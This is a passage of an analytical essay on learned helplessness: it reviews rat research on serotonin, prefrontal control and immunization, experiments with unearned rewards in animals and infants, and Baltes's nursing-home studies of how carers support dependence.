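The event has to last a while because serotonin builds up over repeated shocks. Rats with no earlier shock usually start by running, and in an easy shuttle box they learn to escape within two or three trials, before serotonin reaches the level that would make them passive. The event also has to be aversive. Silencing the prefrontal cortex had no effect on rats that received no shock, so this region isn't holding back a constant tendency to do nothing.

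The revision therefore does not imply that animals are idle by default when safe and well fed. An animal lying comfortably may be resting or may have no reason to get up. These experiments give no evidence that its raphe is unusually active or that the animal would fail to act if it needed to.

One old result seems to count against the revision. Dogs that had been able to stop the shock did only about as well in the shuttle box as untreated dogs, but they should have done better if they had learned something useful. Maier and Seligman suggest that the task was too easy to show a difference, since untreated animals learn it almost at once.

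In 1983 Volpicelli and three colleagues, including Seligman, found that rats that had previously controlled shock learned to escape better than untreated rats. They also kept running for longer when shocks in the shuttle box later became inescapable. In another experiment, rats that had controlled shock a week earlier were slower to learn a new fear.

Control over shock also helped rats in a later contest for warmth. Three or four rats competed for a single warm spot on a cold cage floor, a week after some of them had been shocked. Rats that had been able to stop the shock pushed others away more and held the spot longer. The yoked rats, which could not stop it, did no worse than untreated rats, so control had done more than offset the harm of the shock. The advantage disappeared if the experimenters had silenced the prelimbic cortex during the shock, even though the rats had turned the wheel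 to stop it just as well.

### Why helplessness fades and immunization lasts

The revision can explain why helplessness in rats usually fades within two or three days, which was hard to explain with the original theory. When serotonin builds up in the raphe, it binds to 5-HT1A receptors on the serotonin cells and makes the cells less active. Very high levels make these receptors less sensitive, so they no longer limit the cells' activity properly. For the next few days, even a mild disturbance, such as five minutes with a young rat, produces a large release of serotonin elsewhere in the brain. The receptors recover within three days, and the passivity and fear disappear over the same period.

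This explains the usual time course well. It explains less well why some dogs and rats in the 1960s and 1970s were still helpless after a week. Repeated shocks during testing might have kept some of these animals' receptors from recovering. But a longer-lasting change seems necessary to explain a dog that stayed helpless through a week between tests, and learning is an obvious possibility.

Immunization lasts much longer. In one experiment, adolescent rats received escapable shock, inescapable shock or no shock at 35 days old. The rats that could stop the shock were still protected against the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, as adults.

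The protection also extends to other kinds of stress. Rats placed with a larger, aggressive rat are bound to be defeated, and afterwards they show much the same passivity and serotonin activity as after inescapable shock. Rats that had been able to control shock a week before their defeat did not show these effects. The shock and the defeat took place on different floors, with different experimenters, to make it unlikely that the rats were responding to something familiar.

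Experiencing control changes how the pathway from the cortex to the raphe responds later. Inescapable shock normally doesn't activate this pathway, but in rats that had control over shock a week earlier, it activated the pathway as if they had control again. Silencing the cortex during either the controllable shock or the later inescapable shock prevented immunization.

The change also requires new proteins. When researchers blocked protein production in the medial prefrontal cortex after escapable shock, control still protected the rats from the effects of that shock, but not from those of a later one.

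Maier and Seligman call the altered pathway a circuit for expecting control. They mean that the change makes the rat respond to new adversity as it would to adversity it could control, not that the rat consciously expects control.

Activating the prefrontal cortex with a drug immunized rats when it was done during inescapable shock, but not when nothing unpleasant was happening. Baratta and colleagues infer from this that a person who has only positive experiences may be unable to acquire immunity to adversity. If they are right, even a great deal of control over pleasant things would not protect such a person.

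But the inference goes well beyond the experiment. Years of working for things and getting them might change the pathway in ways that one drug injection into an unstressed rat's cortex does not. Baratta and colleagues also report that a single dose of ketamine protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock a month later. Ketamine activates this pathway and alters its connections, although it has many other effects. The result suggests that the pathway can change without a stressful event, at least with a drug, so the need for adversity is not settled.

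### Control learned as a habit

A rat can turn the wheel to end a shock either as a goal-directed act or out of habit. In rats that press a lever for food, one way to tell the two apart is to make the food less attractive. A goal-directed rat then presses less, while a rat acting out of habit keeps pressing.

Goal-directed learning depends on the dorsomedial striatum and its connections with the prelimbic cortex, while habit learning depends on the dorsolateral striatum and the sensorimotor cortex. In male rats, escapable shock activated the dorsomedial striatum. When Amat and colleagues blocked a type of receptor there during escapable shock, the rats turned the wheel just as well but gained no protection. The same treatment in the dorsolateral striatum made no difference.

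A male rat that ended every shock by habit would therefore be as vulnerable afterwards as a rat with no control. This greatly qualifies the usual summary that control protects, because practice tends to turn goal-directed acts into habits. Recent stress also pushes rats and people towards habit.

Until recently, almost all of this research used male rats. When Baratta and colleagues tested females, control did not protect them. They learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but afterwards they were as fearful, as socially withdrawn and as poor at escaping as their yoked partners. Control also did not reduce the activity of their serotonin cells or immunize them against later shock.

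The female rats relied on habit. Escapable shock mainly activated their dorsolateral striatum, and when the researchers shut this region down, the females learned in the goal-directed way and control protected them. Dopamine, another chemical messenger, appears to be part of the reason. During escapable shock, dopamine in the prelimbic cortex rose only briefly in males but stayed high in females throughout the session and afterwards. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prelimbic cortex also shifted the females to goal-directed learning and gave them the protection that males had.

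Female rats can evidently benefit from control, but this procedure doesn't lead them to learn it in the way that helps. The task may be partly responsible. Animals form habits more readily when rewards depend mainly on how much time has passed than when they depend on the number of responses. In a time-based task with sugar water as the reward, females formed habits sooner than males. Baratta and colleagues think the wheel task resembles that one, and that females might learn differently if relief depended more closely on how much they turned the wheel. They do not know whether women and men differ in a similar way.

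Because of the distinction between habit and goal-directed learning, Maier and Seligman also favour cognitive therapy, which teaches people to examine what causes what, over behaviour therapy. They argue that such thinking needs no words, and give the example of a driver overtaking another car, who keeps adjusting to speeds and distances without talking herself through it. The example fits the rat evidence, but I doubt that the contrast between therapies does. The rats acquired goal-directed knowledge by turning a wheel, and a patient who practises something she used to avoid may well learn from the results too.

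### What control does not change

Another explanation of the protective effect was that the rats learned when they were safe. A rat that has just stopped a shock can expect a short period without another, which might reduce its total fear. Jackson and Minor argued that this reduction was enough to explain the effect without any learning about control. A light or tone at the end of each inescapable shock prevented later helplessness, which supported their argument.

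In 2008 Christianson and colleagues separated the effects of control and safety signals in rats. Damage to the medial prefrontal cortex removed the benefit of control but left the benefit of safety signals intact. Damage to the insular cortex did the reverse. Knowing when it is safe can therefore also protect a rat, but this protection depends on a different part of the brain.

In rats, control doesn't reduce some effects of stress, including the release of stress hormones and changes in the immune system and in daily running. Maier and Seligman point out that the raphe has few if any connections to the part of the hypothalamus that starts the hormone response, so quietening the raphe shouldn't be expected to reduce that response. In dogs, however, control did affect the hormones.

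Even in rats, it is not completely clear which effects control prevents. In 2016 Maier and Seligman listed a weaker preference for sweet tastes as one of them, but in 2023 they and Baratta listed it among the effects that control leaves unchanged. This discrepancy adds to the doubts about helplessness as a model of the loss of pleasure in depression.

### Objections to the revision

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a comment in the Chinese *Journal of Psychological Science*, disputes the claim that passivity is unlearned. It first objects that nobody has shown that the prefrontal cortex receives equal input during escapable and inescapable shock. Maier's group had compared what excites the raphe, which comes after the cortex in the circuit. If inescapable shock reduced the input to the cortex, a lack of control would have an effect of its own. The experiments on the striatum make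 this less likely, because blocking the region that registers control was enough to remove the benefit of having control, but they don't measure the input to the cortex directly.

The second objection is that laboratory rats have probably had little chance to learn that they can control events, so they have no expectation of control to lose. The critics think people become helpless by losing this expectation, as when a student who keeps failing exams gives up. They propose exposing animals to a long period of escapable stress, then a long period of inescapable stress, and comparing them with yoked and untreated groups.

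The order of events was similar in the immunization experiments, where earlier control protected animals against later inescapable shock. If losing control were especially harmful, those animals should have done badly. The critics could reply that the experiments were short, and that an animal might keep trying for a while before it gave up. A longer experiment would help test that possibility.

The critics have a stronger case when it comes to people. Someone who has failed repeatedly can say that she expects to fail again, and people's explanations of their failures affect how far helplessness spreads. This is compatible with the finding that prolonged distress can produce passivity without such an expectation, so the student may be passive for both reasons.

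The older account is still in use. Tafet (2025), in *From learned helplessness to learned controllability*, writes that animals learned that their actions could not influence what happened. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, also treat helplessness as learned, and argue that people could learn controllability too. They hypothesize that such training could relieve depression.

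### Tests in people

Kerr and colleagues came closest to the rat design in a 2012 experiment with people who were afraid of snakes. Participants waited for videos of either snakes or fish, and a signal told them whether they had control over what came next. Whether or not they had control, they had to press a button as fast as possible when a target appeared. A fast enough press replaced the video with a dot if they had control, but if they didn't, the video and the dot were equally likely however fast they pressed. The experimenters adjusted the required speed so that people avoided the videos equally often in both conditions.

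When people had control, they were less anxious while waiting for a snake video, and their ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active. Control over the fish videos did not increase this activity, although people pressed just as hard for them. This agrees with the rat finding that the pathway matters during unpleasant events. In the snake trials, the more active this part of the cortex was, the less active the amygdala was.

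Later brain-scanning studies had broadly similar results. Limbachia and colleagues (2021) found that brain areas that react to threat responded less when people had control over a stressor (*Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*). A study of healthy adults from the same year, *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, linked the medial prefrontal cortex to the expectation of control.

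The word "mediated" is stronger than a brain scan can justify. Scans show which areas are more active when people have control, but not whether the benefit depends on those areas. Maier's group could test this in rats by silencing the cortex and seeing whether the benefit disappeared. It is also uncertain which part of the human brain corresponds to the rat's prelimbic cortex. One proposal is Brodmann area 32, in the front of the cingulate cortex. Even in rats, only perhaps 5% of the output cells in the relevant layer of the prelimbic cortex connect to the dorsal raphe, so a scan showing more activity across the whole area does not establish that those cells are responsible.

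## Experiments with unearned rewards

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from experiments with shocks, noises and other things that animals and people wanted to stop. Carers mostly bring things people want, such as meals, clean clothes and company, so these experiments can't show whether kind care also makes people passive.

Maier and Seligman originally expected free food to do much the same harm as inescapable shock. The 2016 revision gives no reason to expect this, since free food isn't aversive. If free food does slow later learning, the older theory might still be needed to explain some cases.

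### Pigeons and free grain

In 1972 Engberg, Hansen, Welker and Thomas trained one group of pigeons to press a treadle, a kind of pedal, for grain. A second group received grain whatever they did, and a third only learned to eat from the hopper. All the birds then went through autoshaping, a procedure in which a disc on the wall lights up shortly before food arrives. Pigeons usually start to peck the lit disc, although the food comes whether or not they peck. The treadle-trained birds began pecking soonest, and the birds that had received free grain were the slowest to start. Engberg and colleagues called this slowness "learned laziness", with a question mark.

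Gamzu, Williams and Schwartz objected the following year that pecking in autoshaping is largely a Pavlovian reaction to a signal for food, so it shows little about a bird's readiness to work. They also argued that the birds might have learned movements that interfered with pecking. Pigeons given free grain would learn to stand by the hopper, while the others would learn to press the treadle. Engberg and colleagues had removed the treadle before the test but not the hopper, so only the free-grain birds could still do what they had learned instead of pecking.

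Schwartz, Reisberg and Vollmeck (1974), in *Effects Of Treadle Training On Autoshaped Keypecking*, found that earlier training made very little difference to how quickly pigeons learned to peck, but it did affect how much they pecked later. Birds that had earlier been given free food pecked less than untrained birds. So did treadle-trained birds, but only when the treadle was still in the box. A general state of laziness or industriousness shouldn't depend on whether a treadle is present, so Schwartz and colleagues concluded that other movements were competing with pecking.

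Welker (1976), in *Acquisition of a free-operant-appetitive response in pigeons*, used a better test. His pigeons had either pecked a disc for grain, received free grain over a long period, or had brief training with the hopper. They could then get grain only by pressing a treadle. According to Maier and Seligman, Welker left the disc in the box, so the birds trained to peck it had a distraction too. The free-grain birds still learned more slowly, and they fell further behind when they had to press three times for each reward. Rats given inescapable shock had shown the same pattern.

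Because Welker's design answers the first objection and much of the second, his experiment is the best evidence for the effect in pigeons. But Job (1987), in *Learned helplessness in an appetitive discrete-trial T-maze discrimination test*, describes the effect as disappearing after a few trials.

### Conflicting results in rats

Seligman, Meyer and Testa dropped food pellets through the roofs of hungry rats' cages, giving some rats more than others. The rats later had varying degrees of trouble learning to press a bar for food, and some of those that had received the most pellets never learned. Palese (1977), in *Acquisition of a Discrete-Trial-Operant Appetitive Response in Rats*, objected that the groups had received different amounts of food and that no group had earned the same amount, so the result might have come from long familiarity with the pellets.

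Palese trained one group of rats to poke their heads into an opening for food, gave a second group free food, and taught a third only to use the food hopper. All three groups then had to learn to press a bar. On five of nine measures, the free-food rats did reliably worse than the head-poking rats. The hopper-only rats also did worse than the head-poking rats on those measures, and no better than the free-food rats. Working for food had apparently helped the rats learn, but free food had done no detectable harm. Palese still thought his results, together with earlier ones, were compatible with the idea that unearned rewards slow later learning.

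*Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) explains this pattern more naturally. It proposes that when hard effort brings a reward, the feeling of effort becomes somewhat rewarding and so less unpleasant. Because effort feels similar in different tasks, the benefit carries over from one to another. On this account, an animal given free food misses an experience that would have made it more willing to work, but the food need not damage the willingness it already had.

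Mullins and Winefield (1977), in *Immunization and helplessness phenomena in the rat in a nonaversive situation*, placed each of 72 rats on a platform facing doors with different markings. For half the rats, the problem at one stage had no solution, because the markings didn't predict where the food was and the rats found it on a random half of their choices. These rats later did worse at learning which marking led to food, though the harm was smaller if they had solved an easy problem before the unsolvable one.

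Bainbridge had reported a similar impairment in 1973, but his rats had developed a preference for one side, which would have hindered them in the mazes he used afterwards. Mullins and Winefield gave half their rats a choice of twelve doors, with which rats don't usually settle on a fixed position. Even so, an insoluble problem is a poor model of generous care, because a rat that finds a locked door half the time experiences failures as well as unearned rewards, and the impairment may come from the failures.

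Reward is even harder to separate from relief in experiments with people. Job points out that a student who hears "right" may be pleased by the approval or relieved to have escaped disapproval. We can therefore learn little about unearned rewards from Hiroto and Seligman's finding that insoluble problems made students worse at anagrams.

Goodkin reported in 1976 that hungry animals given free food were later slower to learn to escape or avoid shock. The original theory predicts this result, which is harder to explain by a habit of waiting near the food. In 1982 William Oakes, who had supervised Palese's dissertation, and two colleagues reported in "Manna from heaven" that unearned rewards impaired rats' learning.

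But in 1977 Wheatley, Welker and Miles found no such effect in rats learning to press a bar, though Welker had found one in pigeons. Beatty and Maki reported a "failure to observe 'learned laziness' in rats" in 1979, and Job counts their experiment among those in which free food made later learning easier. In Job's own earlier work, free food had sometimes helped later learning and sometimes hindered it.

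### Job's stock-taking

Job criticized several of the rat experiments, including Mullins and Winefield's and two of Bainbridge's, because they lacked a group that earned its food, which a triadic design requires.

He also suspected that the results conflicted because researchers had measured different things. In a 1978 experiment by Winefield, rats that had been rewarded at random were slower to learn which of two brightnesses led to food. In another experiment, rats ran down a straight alley at least as fast after free food as without it. But running down an alley is so simple that it may not reveal trouble learning what works, just as a single crossing of a shuttle box did not reveal helplessness in shocked rats.

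To test this, Job divided 40 hungry rats into four groups. Over seven sessions, rats in one group earned 980 pellets by pressing a bar. Whenever one of them earned a pellet, its yoked partner from the second group received one in the next box. The third group found all of a session's pellets waiting in the food cup, and the fourth received extra food in their home cages. Another experimenter then changed the marks that identified the rats, so Job didn't know which treatment each had received.

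In the test, the rats had to alternate between turning left and right in a T-shaped maze to find food.

| Earlier treatment | Mean trials needed to learn |
|---|---|
| Earned pellets by pressing | 41.2 |
| Extra food in the home cage | 52.9 |
| Whole session's pellets in the cup | 58.6 |
| Yoked: pellets came whatever the rat did | 65.2 |

The yoked rats were reliably slower to learn which turn was rewarded than the rats that had earned their pellets and the rats fed at home. All four groups ran equally fast, so "laziness" is a poor description of the yoked rats' slower learning. Their running speed is also evidence against the objection about competing movements, since a rat that had learned to stand still should have been slow to start.

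Signals unrelated to food can cause a similar difficulty. Maier and Seligman cite a 1971 experiment in which Mellgren and Ost gave rats a signal and food independently of each other. When the signal later began to predict food, these rats took longer to notice than rats with no earlier training.

The comparison with the full cup is less favourable to the theory, because the yoked rats were not reliably slower than the rats that had found a pile of pellets waiting for them. Job argued that the pile was uncontrollable too, and counted at least 30 uncontrollable feedings for each of these rats. But 23 of the 30 were daily meals of the kind every group received, which leaves only seven extra. With ten rats in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, or there may have been none. The comparison matters because a full cup resembles generous care more than pellets dropped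 at odd moments do.

### Infants with mobiles and monkeys with levers

The adult rats in these experiments had already experienced some control, if only over their own movements and meals. Developmental psychologists studied infants, who had experienced much less control.

In 1972 John Watson and Craig Ramey hung mobiles above the cribs of eight-week-old babies. Some babies could make the mobile turn by pressing their heads against a pillow. For others it turned by itself, and a third group had a mobile that stayed still. After two weeks of short daily sessions, only the babies who could turn the mobile were moving their heads more, and they had also begun to smile and coo at it. Watson reported that babies whose mobile had turned by itself later had trouble learning to control one.

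This experiment is closer to kind care than any experiment with shock, since nothing unpleasant happened and the babies were not hungry. But the babies' later difficulty might have come from boredom. A baby who has watched a mobile turn for two weeks may not find it interesting enough to work for.

In a 1986 study, Susan Mineka, Megan Gunnar and Maribeth Champoux reared infant rhesus monkeys in small groups. Some groups could operate levers and other devices to get food, water and treats, while yoked groups received the same things but had no control over them. The monkeys with control later got over their fear of a mechanical toy more quickly than the yoked monkeys and explored an unfamiliar playroom more readily.

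Here control over pleasant things seems to have helped animals face something frightening, which counts against Baratta and colleagues' suggestion that positive experience alone may not immunize. A monkey's first months are also much longer than a few sessions in a box. But monkeys that live together influence one another, so a few groups provide less evidence than the same number of monkeys housed separately would. These findings also concern fear and exploration, and don't show that the yoked monkeys had become worse at learning.

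### Working when food is free

Another group of experiments tested whether animals would stop working for food if they no longer needed to. Neuringer (1969), in *Animals respond for food in the presence of free food*, reported that pigeons pecked a disc for grain while identical grain was freely available, and that rats similarly pressed a lever. Psychologists call this contrafreeloading. Neuringer concluded that producing food could be rewarding in itself.

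The preference for earned food can be very strong. Carlson and Riccio (1976), in *Experience with the reinforcer and the preference for earned rather than free*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then put a dish of 300 free pellets in the box. The typical rat still got 88% of its pellets by pressing the lever on the first day, and 94% on the next two days.

But these figures depended heavily on the rats' earlier experience. Rats that had also received 30 free pellets a day in their home cages during training earned about 69% on the first day. When Carlson and Riccio trained rats with ordinary pellets and tested them with sugar pellets, the rats earned only 39% on the first day. They argued that during training the taste of a pellet becomes a signal to press for another. If so, the rats may have kept pressing without finding the work rewarding in itself.

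Rats and pigeons that have never worked for food are much less likely to start working for it when free food is available. Welker and Weidenman (1978) made this point in *Do rats and pigeons readily acquire instrumental responses for food* after finding very few experiments with untrained animals. In one of those experiments, four rats lived for more than three months with both a food lever and a full dish of food. Two began pressing noticeably more only after 30 and 48 days, and on average the rats got between 2% and 14% of their pellets from the lever.

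How an animal grew up also affected whether it worked for food. *The effect of rearing environments on the contrafreeloading phenomenon in rats* (Coburn and Tarte, 1976) compared four rats from bare cages with four from enriched ones. The rats from bare cages soon learned to press and earned between 43% and 79% of their food. The rats from enriched cages hardly pressed, even when Coburn and Tarte took the free food away.

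The second group had probably never found out what the lever did, because they had no need to, so this evidence doesn't show that they were helpless. Welker and Weidenman suggest that the rats from bare cages learned sooner because they were unusually active and so hit the lever more often. Free food can evidently leave an animal without a skill by removing the reason to learn it, even if its general ability to learn is intact.

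Not all species prefer to work for food. For *Pigeons Consistently Prefer Easy Over Harder Access to Food* (2018), Anselme, Dreher and Güntürkün offered pigeons one bowl of uncovered grain and another with the grain under sawdust. The pigeons strongly preferred the uncovered grain, even after six sessions with only the covered grain. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, gerbils chose 200 sunflower seeds mixed with sand over 1,000 without it. Anselme and colleagues write that contrafreeloading, or working for food when free food is available, is most likely when animals are not very hungry, the effort is moderate and food is not too scarce.

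Even when free food does stop an animal from acting, the animal may start again when the food runs out. Epstein and Skinner (1980), in *Resurgence of responding after the cessation of response-independent reinforcement*, worked with pigeons that pecked rapidly at a moving dot that appeared before food. Once the food came independently of the dot, the pigeons almost stopped pecking. When the food stopped altogether, they began again at nearly 200 pecks a minute. They had kept the behaviour while the food was free, but pecking a dot is a simple act that they already knew well.

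### How much the evidence supports

The evidence that unearned rewards impair later learning is much weaker than the evidence that inescapable shock does. Welker's and Job's experiments suggest that the effect can occur, at least when the new task is hard to work out. But the groups were small, other careful experiments found no effect, and almost nobody seems to have studied the question since the 1980s. The evidence that earning rewards is beneficial is somewhat better, because the results from Palese's rats and from the young monkeys both support it.

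These experiments also leave out the situation that matters most for long-term care, in which the help continues. The researchers usually gave animals free food for days or weeks, then withdrew it and measured how well the hungry animals learned to get their own. Someone in permanent, reliable care may never have to do this. She could stop doing things for herself because she has no reason to do them, and to an observer this might look just like an inability to learn.

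## Observations of carers and residents in nursing homes

Nursing-home residents usually receive help for as long as they live in the home, and none of the free-food experiments reproduced this. In the 1980s, Margret Baltes and her colleagues studied this continuing help directly in three homes in Pennsylvania and two in Berlin. They recorded, moment by moment, what residents did and how the people around them reacted, without changing the care.

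### How the observers coded behaviour

*Das Abhängigkeitsunterstützungskript im Pflegesetting* (Lukas, 2007), a psychology dissertation from the University of Trier, describes in detail the method used by Baltes's group. The group first followed residents and staff in one American home from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. for two days and sorted what they saw into categories.

Observers coded a resident's behaviour as independent self-care if she washed herself or said that she wanted to, and as dependent self-care if she asked for help, accepted it, or refused to wash without it. Other categories covered constructive activity such as talking or reading, destructive acts such as throwing food, and passivity such as staring at the wall. Carers supported independence if they praised a resident for washing herself, and dependence if they urged her to accept help or scolded her for washing herself. If the carer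 stayed within two metres and did not react, the observer coded "no response".

The observers watched each resident in three-minute sessions, mostly at times when residents and carers interacted a lot, such as morning care. Every ten seconds they entered a code on a portable device, alternating between the resident and the carer. The residents were about 80 on average, nine in ten were women, and they had typically lived in the home for about three years. Baltes's group excluded residents who were completely bedridden, severely disoriented or acutely ill, so the results may not hold for people with advanced dementia.

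### Sequential lag analysis

Counting how often carers help doesn't show whether they are responding to what residents do. An aide who helps everyone all morning will often help just after a resident holds out her arms for a sleeve, but just as often after a resident buttons her own blouse.

Sequential lag analysis deals with this by comparing how often a reaction occurs overall (the base probability) with how often it occurs after a particular act (the conditional probability). If the conditional probability is reliably higher, the act predicts the reaction. "Lag 1" is the next ten-second interval and "lag 2" the one after that, so the researchers could also see how quickly a reaction came and how long it lasted.

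Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Observers record 400 acts of self-care and note what the carer does in the next interval.

| Resident's act | Number of acts | Carer supports dependence | Carer supports independence | No response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent | 100 | 70 | 5 | 25 |
| Independent | 300 | 50 | 25 | 225 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 30 | 250 |

The base probability of support for dependence is 120/400, or 0.30. After a dependent act it is 70/100, or 0.70. If carers took no notice of what residents did, we would expect support for dependence after about 30 of the 100 dependent acts, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. The observed 70 is nearly nine standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

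Support for independence has a base probability of 30/400, or 0.075, so we would expect it after 22.5 of the 300 independent acts. It came after 25, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In this example, a resident's independent acts have no detectable effect on whether she gets encouragement.

The carers also supported dependence after 50 of the 300 independent acts, twice as often as they supported independence. That is a probability of 0.17, well below the base probability of 0.30, so residents who acted independently received less of this kind of help than usual. The two-to-one ratio alone could suggest that the carers were undermining residents who tried to manage alone, so some of the real results also need to be compared with the base probability.

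Lag analysis is closely related to the contingency that defines control. For dependent acts and support for them, that contingency would be 0.53, which is the probability of support after a dependent act (0.70) minus its probability otherwise (0.17). Lag analysis gives a smaller difference, 0.40, because it subtracts the base probability of support, which is calculated over all acts, including dependent ones.

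### What happened in the homes

*Independence and Dependence in Self-Care Behaviors in Nursing Home Residents* (Baltes, Burgess and Stewart, 1980) observed six staff members and the 48 residents they cared for on one ward, for an hour each morning over 11 days. Residents were more capable than the stereotype of the helpless old person suggests. Independent self-care made up 66% of their recorded behaviour and dependent self-care only 10%. Staff gave no response half the time, supported dependence 30% of the time and supported independence 11% of the time. They most often did not respond when residents did something for themselves, but almost always supported dependent behaviour.

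Barton, Baltes and Orzech (1980), in *Etiology of dependence in older nursing home residents during morning care*, introduced the lag analysis in a different home. Over 23 days they recorded 563 acts by 36 residents and 865 by 17 staff members. Residents again acted independently more often than dependently, but staff supported dependence almost four times as often as independence. Staff were most likely to react to a dependent act by supporting dependence, and were clearly more likely than usual to do so, especially in the next ten seconds.

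After a resident acted independently, these staff were three times as likely to support dependence as independence. As in the invented example, though, they were slightly less likely than usual to support dependence. They were also slightly more likely to encourage independence for about 20 seconds, before encouragement returned to its low base level.

Residents still did a lot for themselves, even though staff reliably rewarded dependence. Barton and colleagues suggested that independent behaviour might be rewarding in itself, or that people other than staff might be encouraging it. The next study, *On the social ecology of dependence and independence in elderly nursing home residents* (1983), tested the second possibility by including everyone the residents dealt with. About half of these people were staff and a third were other residents. The researchers observed 40 residents for 14 days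 on each of three occasions, three months apart.

| Resident's behaviour | Share of all behaviour | What followed from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | About half | No particular response |
| Constructive activity | About a quarter | Support some of the time |
| Independent self-care | 19% | No particular response |
| Dependent self-care | 3% | Continuous support |
| Destructive | 3% | No particular response |

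Independent self-care did not make any reaction more or less likely, so other people were evidently not making up for the staff's silence. It was most likely to be followed by more independent self-care. Baltes suggested that each step rewards the one before and prompts the next, which psychologists call chaining. For example, a woman might wash her face, then put on cream, then comb her hair.

Praise might also have looked rarer than it was because it came only once, at the end of a long task, while behaviour was counted every ten seconds. To check this, Baltes and three colleagues coded new acts separately from continuing ones in a 1987 study in Berlin. New acts were more common, which counts against that explanation. The result is compatible with chaining, but a simpler account is that residents wash and dress because they want to be clean and dressed, and may not need anyone's approval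 to do so.

An earlier Berlin study had repeated the 1983 design and found more activity in the home. Constructive activity made up half of residents' behaviour, and passivity about a fifth. Half of what the staff did supported independence or activity, and 22% supported dependence. Even so, staff responded to dependent self-care with support for dependence more reliably than they responded to independent self-care with encouragement. Carers can therefore do a good deal to encourage people and still respond more consistently to dependence than to independence.

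In *The dependency-support script in institutions*, Baltes and Wahl (1992) extended the observations to older people cared for at home, to see whether the same patterns occurred outside institutions.

### The two scripts

Baltes called the dependency-support and independence-ignore patterns scripts because they looked like routines that people follow without deciding each time. The dependency-support script appeared in all five nursing-home studies, but the independence-ignore script varied more. Staff in the first home mostly did nothing when a resident acted independently. In the 1983 study, people did react at times, but no more often after independent acts than at other moments. Carers in the second American home quite often responded to independence by supporting dependence rather than ignoring it. In all three cases, a resident gained little or no extra attention by managing alone.

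Baltes and Wahl (1996), in *Patterns of Communication in Old-Age*, concluded that the scripts applied in both private homes and institutions, to both staff and relatives, and to both men and women, regardless of a person's health or length of stay. They also described the scripts as specific to old age, which the group had examined by comparing old people with children.

### Why carers follow them

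According to Lukas, the participating homes aimed to correct dependence, or at least to preserve residents' independence as long as possible, so the carers in these studies were not acting on official policy.

Baltes thought that carers expected residents to be incompetent. A carer who knows that a woman can't walk may assume that she can't manage her tablets either, and automatically take over. Dannefer and colleagues describe a longer process, which the sociologist Vern Bengtson called the "cycle of induced incompetence". People expect old people to decline, so they treat an ordinary mistake as a sign that decline has begun. The old person may come to believe that she is declining, and use her abilities less.

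Carers also play a part, most visibly by helping. In both Berlin studies, residents tended to go along with whatever their partners encouraged. When carers ignore independent behaviour, they are often just being polite. Adults don't normally congratulate one another on washing, and a carer may look away from an intimate task out of respect, so it would be unfair to read every "no response" as neglect.

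Dressing a resident is also usually faster than waiting while she dresses herself, and praising her takes time that the aide could spend with other residents. Dannefer and colleagues write that most American nursing homes have too few staff to meet federal standards, and that managers tightly schedule their staff's hours.

Lukas tested some of these explanations in experiments. She had 172 students, and then 214 professional carers, read scenes about a woman doing everyday tasks, such as dressing, and asked what they would do in the carer's place. She varied how independent the woman was and whether the carer was in a hurry. Both groups generally intended to support the woman's independence, but this intention was weaker under time pressure and among impatient people.

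Negative beliefs about old age did not clearly predict what people intended to do, and the pattern did not clearly depend on whether the woman was old. This weakens the idea that stereotypes drive the scripts, and it fits poorly with Baltes and Wahl's claim that the scripts are specific to old age. But carers know which answers look good, and reading about a hurry is different from having eight people to dress before breakfast. A stereotype might still influence what a carer does automatically, even if it doesn't affect her questionnaire answers.

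### Why Baltes did not call it helplessness

Lukas illustrates the difference with an imaginary resident who wants to take her tablets at the prescribed times. In one version, staff bring them an hour before lunch on some days and ten minutes before on others. When she asks for them, staff sometimes give them to her at once and sometimes tell her off. She can't tell what asking will achieve and may give up trying to look after her health, which is close to learned helplessness.

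In the other version, staff are warm and approving when she waits quietly, and ignore or criticize her when she tries to take charge. She may end up just as passive, but because she has correctly learned that waiting works.

Baltes argued that the homes she observed were like the second version, because people there responded quite differently to different behaviours. Dependent behaviour was the most reliable way to get attention and contact, which most people want and which residents may have had few other ways to get. Being dependent could therefore give a resident some indirect control over the people around her.

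The argument is convincing for dependent self-care, because the lag analyses show the difference in probabilities that control requires. But dependent self-care made up only 3% of behaviour in the 1983 study. Passivity made up about half and brought no particular response, so attention can hardly have been maintaining it. Learned dependency leaves most of the inactivity in that home unexplained. Some of the passive residents may have been helpless, but others could have been tired, bored, depressed, sedated or just content to sit. Under the 2016 revision, helplessness would also require prolonged distress, which the observers' codes didn't record.

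In their 1987 study, Baltes and her colleagues coded the form of each act as well as its type. They found that more than 80% of dependent self-care consisted of going along with the other person. Residents very rarely asked for help. The researchers concluded that the carers and others who interacted with the residents were in charge of these exchanges.

This makes the resident's control much weaker than the word suggests. A woman who keeps an aide beside her by letting herself be dressed has some effect on what happens, but she can't summon the aide, choose the time or decide what they do together. Most of these residents were compliant, and few were skilled at requesting help, although the theory might lead us to expect that skill in dependent people. If a carer stopped offering help, a compliant resident might go without it for some time before asking.

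### What dependence can be good for

Baltes later took a more favourable view of dependence. In her 1996 book, she described it as one resourceful way of adapting to the losses of old age, and said it can contribute to ageing well. She objected to treating independence as a virtue and dependence as a failure, a habit she saw as largely North American, and drew on European, Japanese and feminist thought to correct it.

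Part of her case was that dependence can save effort. With her husband, the psychologist Paul Baltes, she had argued that people age well by concentrating on fewer activities and putting more into the ones that matter most to them. Accepting help can be part of this. Suppose dressing takes a woman 40 minutes and leaves her too tired for anything else before lunch. If an aide dresses her in ten, she gives up some independence but can spend the morning with friends or finish a letter. Insisting that she dress herself for the sake of independence would then be a mistake.

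This seems right, so dependence in one activity doesn't automatically mean that care has gone wrong. But the benefit depends on whether the resident can choose what to hand over and has something to do with the time. The observers' categories couldn't distinguish a woman who accepted help to save her strength for her friends from one who accepted it because nobody would wait. Since residents in the 1987 study mostly followed someone else's lead, we can't assume that many of them were saving effort on purpose. To find out, researchers would have to ask residents what they wanted to keep doing, and see whether help in the morning led them to do more of those things in the afternoon.

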